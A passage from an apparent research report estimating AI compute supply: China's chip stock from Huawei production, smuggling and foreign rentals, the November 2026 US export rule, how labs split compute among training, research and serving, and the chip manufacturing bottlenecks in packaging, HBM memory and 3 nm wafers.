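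Epoch AI considers a very favourable case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, at least 13 times its 2026 output but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip to use this technique isn't due until 2030.

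### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China using court cases and news investigations, which show chips leaving legitimate suppliers, and interviews with sellers, which show chips on the Chinese market.

The known cases of suspected smuggling involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for about 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. Courts haven't yet ruled on many of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total from these cases before adding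 an allowance for undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China depends most on the share of diverted chips that investigators have found. Epoch guesses that this share is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. At 25%, the total is four times the number of known smuggled chips, while at 80% it is only 1.25 times that number. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

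The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells, then adds chips that bypass the market. If 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips in a year and handled 82% of the trade, smugglers would have brought in 150,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 183,000 chips. Sales per seller are very uncertain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The method's median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

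Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's AI computing power. The agreement between the methods only modestly supports the total, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

Other estimates are similar but share some of the same inputs. Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on their figure to get 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. That assumption is consistent with a Financial Times investigation, which found that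 Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was both the most wanted and most widely available model on the black market.

The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade gives a partial check. If the missing servers had as much computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, they held about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, a believable amount for one smuggling route. However, Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, so some of these may be the same chips that went missing there.

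### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips in other countries even when they couldn't import them. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI compute that month, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips.

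That third is about 1.2 million H100e, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Nearly all the rented compute at known sites is in three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026.

ChinaTalk's figures, which it calls illustrative, imply more compute inside China than customs records do. If the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad is a fifth of their total, they have about 4.8 million at home. Epoch AI's customs-based estimates put only about 3 million in China by mid-2026, and Huawei's production and H200 deliveries since then would have added perhaps half a million. With about 3.5 million at home, rented chips would be about a quarter of the total. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expected the same share by the end of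 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The rule BIS issued on 16 November, in force since 19 November, targets these rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of remote compute. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked data centres. If an operator won't say whether it has Chinese customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows that the operator has them.

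BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American buyers. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, except in preapproved cases. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator with chips already abroad needs permission if it later starts using them to provide restricted access. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences.

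The rule has loopholes. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos an app shows. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which has a short-video platform. Inspectors would have trouble telling whether that customer's chips are ranking videos or training a language model.

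ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of compute in large clusters. It estimates that by the end of 2028 the delay would be a little more than a month for every 10% of rented compute the rule stops, or five to six months if the rule stops half. How much it stops will depend on the licences BIS grants and on enforcement, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly.

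### Do the controls slow China or help Huawei?

Trump defended H200 sales to China by saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips and help American companies stay ahead, as Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reported. On this view, export controls give Huawei customers and money that would otherwise go to Nvidia.

Huawei has gained customers. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Bernstein analysts estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Chinese companies are also buying more of the equipment that Huawei would need to stack processor circuits. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such equipment, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

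But more demand can't raise Huawei's output much while the company is short of memory and manufacturing capacity. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Huawei couldn't even meet demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imported H200s add to China's compute without replacing Ascends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

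Over a longer period, Huawei's extra revenue could pay for better chips and give Chinese suppliers a reason to expand. It is hard to know how much of that investment would disappear if Nvidia could sell freely. Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington had lifted its own restriction, which suggests that Beijing would support Chinese chipmakers even without American controls. But those controls may have made it more determined to do so.

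The argument also depends on which controls people mean. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools limit what Huawei can sell them. A government could therefore allow H200 sales and keep the other restrictions, as the United States has done since January 2026. The case for this policy depends on how much the sales would reduce Chinese investment in chips, and it is weakest if Beijing would pay for that investment regardless.

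Chinese AI models are ambiguous evidence of the effect of export controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. This suggests that Chinese labs still depend on American hardware but can get it by renting or smuggling. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models in July 2026 despite the controls. Chinese labs can save compute by learning from published methods or training on the outputs of stronger models, so a lead in compute doesn't necessarily produce an equal lead in models. A chip shortage may limit Chinese labs less in training models than in serving them to large numbers of users.

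## From a stock of chips to a training run

A lab's chip count limits the size of its largest training run, but labs stay far below that limit. Many of their chips are serving users or running experiments, and the chips assigned to a big run typically do no more than half the arithmetic they could. Two labs with equal stocks of chips can therefore train models of very different sizes.

### The calculation

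The size of a run depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30% to 50% for large runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another. Suppose a lab assigns 500,000 H100e to one run, less than a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. With 8-bit numbers, 30% utilisation and 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is

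500,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about five times the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, xAI's Grok 4 of 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same chips could also produce a run smaller than Grok 4's or one many times larger:

| Precision | Utilisation | Days | Training compute of 500,000 H100e | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 15% | 50 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.6× |
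| 16-bit | 30% | 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 8-bit | 30% | 100 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5× |
| 8-bit | 50% | 100 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9× |
| 8-bit | 30% | 200 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10× |
| 8-bit | 50% | 200 | 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 17× |

Grok 4 probably no longer holds the record for training compute. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 200,000 H100e for 90 days at 40% utilisation, and each of the five big American labs had at least three times that many at the end of 2025.

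Differences in numerical precision complicate such comparisons. Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a lab that switches to 8 bits can double its recorded training compute without the model learning twice as much.

Running for longer looks like the easiest way to get more out of a fixed number of chips, but it stops paying off at some point. Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way, and a lab that starts later can use the better ones. If these improvements multiply what a dollar of computing achieves by *g* each year, the best length for a run that has to finish by a given date is

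run length in years = 1 ÷ ln *g*

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that chips' performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give a *g* of about 4.05, and so a run of 8.6 months. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

### How labs divide their compute

OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best-studied case. Epoch AI works from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion is only one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. If that cost was spread over two years, OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Research and training together then cost $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the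 $6.8 billion total.

Little of that money went into final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges, such as 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2, give a cost of about $370 million.

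The rest of the R&D compute went to trying out ideas at smaller scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. A big run can also occupy a large share of a lab's chips for a while without using much of its annual compute. A run that takes a third of the chips for a third of the year uses only a ninth of the year's compute.

Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the idea that followers may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% without that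 model. At both companies, final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

The evidence for 2025 is less consistent. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for serving customers, so R&D took 64% of those payments. But the accounts don't show how much of the money paid for compute, and OpenAI also rented from other companies. R&D's share therefore probably fell from nearly three-quarters in 2024 to somewhere between a half and two-thirds, while the amount spent on it rose by at least 60%.

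| Lab and period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% to 64% | 36% to 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34%, including free users |

Epoch AI splits Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into a reported $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which it estimates from the company's revenue and profit margin. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. Anthropic says customers wanted more than it could supply, so the low share partly reflects a shortage of compute to sell.

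### Reinforcement learning and agents

Until 2024, nearly all training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns the result into a useful assistant, typically took about 1% as much. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

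Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. For example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer kind. OpenAI seems to have taken this approach. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, and more problems to train on, than OpenAI had time for.

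Such savings come from starting at a very low base. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and any further growth would have to come out of the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

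Reinforcement learning also gets fewer operations out of each chip. Most of the work is generating attempts, a form of inference, which uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully. For the Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training and mostly below 20% in reinforcement learning. A lab that moves chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning will therefore report less training compute for the same money.

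AI agents blur the division further, because lab staff now use them for research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The chips doing this work are running inference for R&D. The estimate for Anthropic likewise groups the company's own use of Claude with training and research. The R&D share can therefore grow even as chips spend more of their time on inference.

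### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Costs have risen more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because each dollar bought more computing.

In a separate analysis of large models since 2018, Epoch AI broke the growth into three parts:

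| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly for these models. The figures differ because many developers disclose only some of the numbers. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but only 22 models have usable figures for it.

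More and faster chips account for 2.4-fold growth a year, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth in the speed of the largest AI supercomputers. The rest of the growth came from running the machines for longer. OpenAI's whole fleet grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the machines used for single runs kept growing at their earlier rate in those years, each run used a shrinking share of the fleet.

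The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which aren't always the best ones. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. At fivefold growth a year, they would have reached 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but it didn't clearly outperform its rivals.

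### Estimating runs that labs don't describe

When a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data, outsiders can count the operations without knowing anything about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model activates only some of its parameters at a time, the calculation counts just the active ones.

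When a developer describes the hardware it used, Epoch AI estimates the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation (the share of that speed achieved) and the training time. OpenAI said that training its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 60,000 times as much compute.

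For many recent models neither kind of information is public, so Epoch AI estimates their training compute by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It used this method to estimate that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The method will overestimate the compute of a lab whose training methods are unusually efficient, because its models score higher than their compute alone would predict. The estimates also can't be used to test whether more compute makes models better, because the method assumes that it does.

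Epoch AI's most reliable estimates of training compute could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative ones by a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is in the speculative group because it rests on secondhand reports. At fivefold growth a year, training compute takes more than two years to grow by a factor of 31.

Errors of that size matter less for a long trend than for a recent change. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, with a 90% range of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022, the range was 1.5 to 11.8. Data on closed frontier models have been scarce since early 2025, about when Grok 3 became the first model Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. The fivefold figure is therefore good evidence about growth from 2020 to early 2025, but weak evidence about whether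 growth sped up or slowed down in 2026.

### Training across several sites

A lab's chips are spread over many data centres, and whether one training run can use them all depends on how often the chips need to exchange results. The most demanding exchanges are between chips that share the arithmetic within a single layer of the model, so these chips have to be close together. A model with 100 layers might need 400 such exchanges for each batch of text. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so chips that far apart would spend at least 2 seconds per batch waiting. Inside a rack, the delay for each exchange is only microseconds.

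Separate sites can instead each hold a complete copy of the model and train it on different text. They then need to combine their corrections only once per training step, which may last several seconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters. Bandwidth matters more. For a model with a trillion parameters, the corrections come to 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Two sites that exchange them every 10 seconds need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction, which one pair of modern optical fibres can carry. Combining the corrections only every 100 steps would cut the average to 16 gigabits per second, but the copies diverge between exchanges and may learn less from the same computing.

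Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites. The sites can generate attempts and send back text, which takes little bandwidth, but they need to receive the updated model regularly. Sending a terabyte of parameters every ten minutes takes about 13 gigabits per second.

Some developers have already spread training runs across several sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centres. These may have been close together, since Epoch AI based its estimate of the run on evidence about one Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, which it had trained with reinforcement learning on computers around the world. The model has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that dedicated fibre would connect its new Fairwater site in Atlanta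 with the one in Wisconsin, so that a single training job could use both.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", spread over several suppliers and four families of chips. This shows that Anthropic can move work between sites, but not that any single run spans them. Combining different kinds of chips in one run would be harder than linking two sites with the same hardware, because the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones whenever they exchanged data.

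## Chip manufacturing as a limit

The supply of AI chips depends on factories that make processors, factories that make memory, and factories that join the two. In late 2026 none of them can keep up with orders. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's most advanced processor lines and its packaging lines were all short of capacity, and memory makers had little left to sell either. More money doesn't fix these shortages quickly, because a new chip factory takes two to three years to build.

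### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts on a silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across, where TSMC builds circuits layer by layer. For many of the layers, a lithography machine shines light through a stencil, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. A wafer of the 3-nanometre (3 nm) generation goes through about 70 of these exposures. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, the rectangles that hold the circuits. The largest die a machine can print at once is 26 by 33 mm, and each Blackwell chip joins two dies close to that size. Typically 50% to 85% of dies work, and larger dies fail more often.

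SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking thin dies of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers. The B300, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems, has eight stacks that hold 288 gigabytes (GB) in total.

TSMC joins processor dies and memory stacks in a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The process places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. If this step fails, the dies and memory already attached are wasted.

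Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging, which uses the HBM, happens about 8 weeks before. A chip that ships at the end of December therefore needs its dies by early September and its HBM by early November. If deployment takes another quarter, the chip goes into use around the end of March. The lags vary by chip, and a later version of Epoch AI's model uses 10 weeks for processor dies, counted from when the wafer is finished.

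### Finding the tightest step

Epoch AI looks for the tightest step by comparing what the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) use with what the world produces:

share of supply = amount the four designers use ÷ world supply

It gets the first number by multiplying chip sales by the wafers and memory that each chip needs, then allowing for failed parts and unsold stock. It estimates the supply of processor wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from analysts' reports, and HBM from memory makers' sales. In 2025 the four designers used about $31.5 billion of HBM, or 90% of the $35 billion world market.

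According to Epoch AI's first analysis for 2025, AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS chip-packaging capacity, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers (3 nm to 5 nm generations). Its more detailed model gives 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for wafers.

Phone and computer makers used most of the advanced wafers, so the four AI chip designers could gain wafers without taking them from each other or waiting for new capacity. If all other customers had given up a ninth of their wafers, the four designers could have doubled their share from 10% to 20%. They could also afford to bid high. The parts of an H200 cost Nvidia about $3,480, and Nvidia sold the chip for $25,000 or more. When AI chip designers already use nearly all of an input, one of them can get more only by taking it from another or waiting for new capacity.

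A high share doesn't by itself prove a shortage. TSMC built its CoWoS lines almost entirely for AI chips, so the four designers' share would be high even if some lines stood idle. The evidence for a shortage is stronger because TSMC and the memory makers also said they had sold out.

The quarterly figures suggest that the tightest step changed during 2025:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS used | Share of HBM used |
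|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later. Memory became scarcer because new chips need more of it. For example, a B300 has twice as much memory as an H200.

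The jump in the HBM share in early 2025 exaggerates how quickly the memory supply tightened. China's stockpiling had just ended, which raised the American share but also left more memory for American designers. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess when Nvidia bought the memory in its unsold and unfinished chips. Epoch AI's yearly figures are more reliable. It estimates that Nvidia used 69% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, and the market research firm TrendForce estimates 68%.

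Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

### From packaging wafers to gigawatts

The same inputs give a rough ceiling on how many chips the world could make in 2026. Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites estimates of just over 106,000 for 2026. If capacity grows steadily from one figure to the other during 2026, it averages 88,000 wafers a month, or 1.06 million for the year.

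A B300's two processor dies, with four memory stacks on either side, cover a rectangle of about 55 by 52 mm. About 16 such rectangles fit on a round wafer. If 95% of the packages work, the calculation is

1.06 million wafers × 16 × 0.95 ≈ 16.1 million chips

Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100e and needs 2,216 watts of IT power, so these chips would provide about 41 million H100e and draw 36 GW.

For memory, the starting point is Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Their figures imply that chip designers need about 35 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. Eight gigabits make a gigabyte, so that is 4.38 billion GB:

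4.38 billion GB ÷ 288 GB per chip × 0.95 ≈ 14.4 million chips

| Input in 2026 | B300 chips | Computing power | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 million CoWoS wafers | 16.1 million | 41 million H100e | 36 GW |
| 35 billion gigabits of HBM | 14.4 million | 37 million H100e | 32 GW |

Memory is the tighter limit, but only by about 10%, which is less than the uncertainty in either figure. Which limit is tighter also depends on the chip. The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, has the same 8-bit speed but only 192 GB of memory. The same HBM would be enough for 21.6 million B200s, so packaging would become the tighter limit.

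The HBM figure measures demand, but reported supply is similar. Megaobzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже* gives 12 billion for Samsung and 18 billion for SK Hynix in 2026, which leaves about 5 billion for Micron. The article labels these figures gigabytes, but they must be gigabits, since 30 billion gigabytes would supply about 100 million B300s.

Actual output will be lower than either ceiling. If sales keep growing at the rate seen since 2024, chip companies will sell about 29 million H100e in 2026. Some of the memory goes into chips that need more of it for the same computing power, such as the H200, which uses 141 GB per H100e compared with the B300's 114 GB. Server processors and other products take up some of the packaging capacity.

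### Why memory is so scarce

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as one of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much for HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin chips. According to *AI記憶體超級循環來了 明年HBM合約價看漲數倍*, a report from the Taiwanese financial news outlet 鉅亨網, the three big makers will raise HBM's share of their DRAM wafers from 18% at the end of 2025 to 30% at the end of 2027, but HBM will still provide only 13% of the gigabits they produce.

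Memory makers used to have a clear reason to switch wafers to HBM, because it earned more. But in the first quarter of 2026, server memory began to bring in more revenue per wafer, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027*. HBM prices had risen more slowly because buyers had fixed them in long contracts.

HBM prices are now catching up. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports a forecast that the average price will rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70 in 2027. The memory in a chip with 288 GB would then cost about $8,500, up from about $3,800. Nvidia charged at least $33,000 for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system, so chip buyers can probably absorb the increase. Higher prices may shift some wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but they can't add factory space.

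A fall in sales of phones and computers would free enough wafers to meet only part of the demand for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. But the wafers used to make that DRAM could make only 7 to 9 billion gigabits of HBM, or 20% to 26% of demand. Their main forecast is a fall of 10% to 15%, which would free enough wafers to meet about 8% to 16% of demand. To turn those wafers into HBM, memory makers would also need more equipment to stack the dies.

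Chip designers can get more chips from the same memory supply by using less memory per chip. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reports that several are considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12. The same number of dies would make 50% more stacks, but each gigabit would cost 10% to 20% more because every stack also needs a base die.

Samsung and SK Hynix together plan to supply 44 billion gigabits of HBM in 2027, up 47% from 2026. The total computing power of chips sold each year has been growing much faster, about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power can outgrow memory if each gigabyte supports more arithmetic. For example, Rubin has as much memory as a B300 but does at least twice as many 16-bit operations per second. A memory shortage therefore limits the number of chips more than it limits their total computing power in H100e. The shortage is a bigger problem for AI agents,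 which depend more on memory.

TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that DRAM supply will fall 1% to 2% short of demand in 2026 and further short in 2027. Several new production lines will open in 2027, but they won't add much output until 2028.

Buyers have responded by signing long-term contracts. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes three- to five-year contracts with AI and cloud companies. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Such deals make it safer for memory makers to expand, but they leave less memory for buyers without contracts.

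### Are 3 nm wafers next?

The 10% share of advanced wafers in 2025 is a poor guide to 2027 because it combines the 3 nm and 5 nm generations. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used 5 nm or its 4 nm variant, but Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3 nm, so AI companies are now competing for a much smaller supply of wafers.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI's share leaves out, so comparing the two estimates exaggerates how fast AI's share has grown. Still, AI companies are running out of other customers to outbid. In 2026, taking a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones would give Nvidia enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, provided it could also get the memory and packaging. In 2027, only 14% of 3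 nm wafers are forecast to go to anything other than AI.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in early 2026 that filling a gigawatt of data centres with Rubins takes about 55,000 wafers made on a 3 nm process. TSMC made about 400,000 such wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.6 million a year. If AI got 86% of them and used them all for Rubin systems, that would be enough for 25 GW a year. HBM supply in 2026 is already enough for about 32 GW of B300s, and it will grow in 2027. Unless TSMC expands 3 nm production substantially, those wafers could well become the tightest limit.

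In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's chips were their bottleneck, Stratechery reported. Nvidia had reserved capacity early by placing orders it couldn't cancel. According to Patel, when Google asked for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026.

Packaging is still a problem. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as easing and argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging lines than its wafer supply could fill. But by July, Wei was calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

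Reports differ on how fast packaging capacity will grow. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that include a target of 227,000 wafers a month in 2027, more than twice the 2026 figure. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports slower growth, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028.

If packages get bigger, the number of chips will grow more slowly than the number of wafers. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the size of the largest single die, according to *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware). About 10 of these fit on a wafer, compared with 16 B300s. If every package moved to the larger size, doubling the number of wafers would yield only about 25% more packages. Each could hold more processor dies and memory, though, so computing power could grow faster than the number of packages. Newer chips also take longer to test. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four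 times as long as Hopper, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long.

### When the new factories open

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach its target, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third. Analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with typically four or five in the past.

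Most of this spending won't produce chips until 2027 or later. The dates for TSMC come from its October investor conference, as reported in NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*:

| New capacity | What it will make | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
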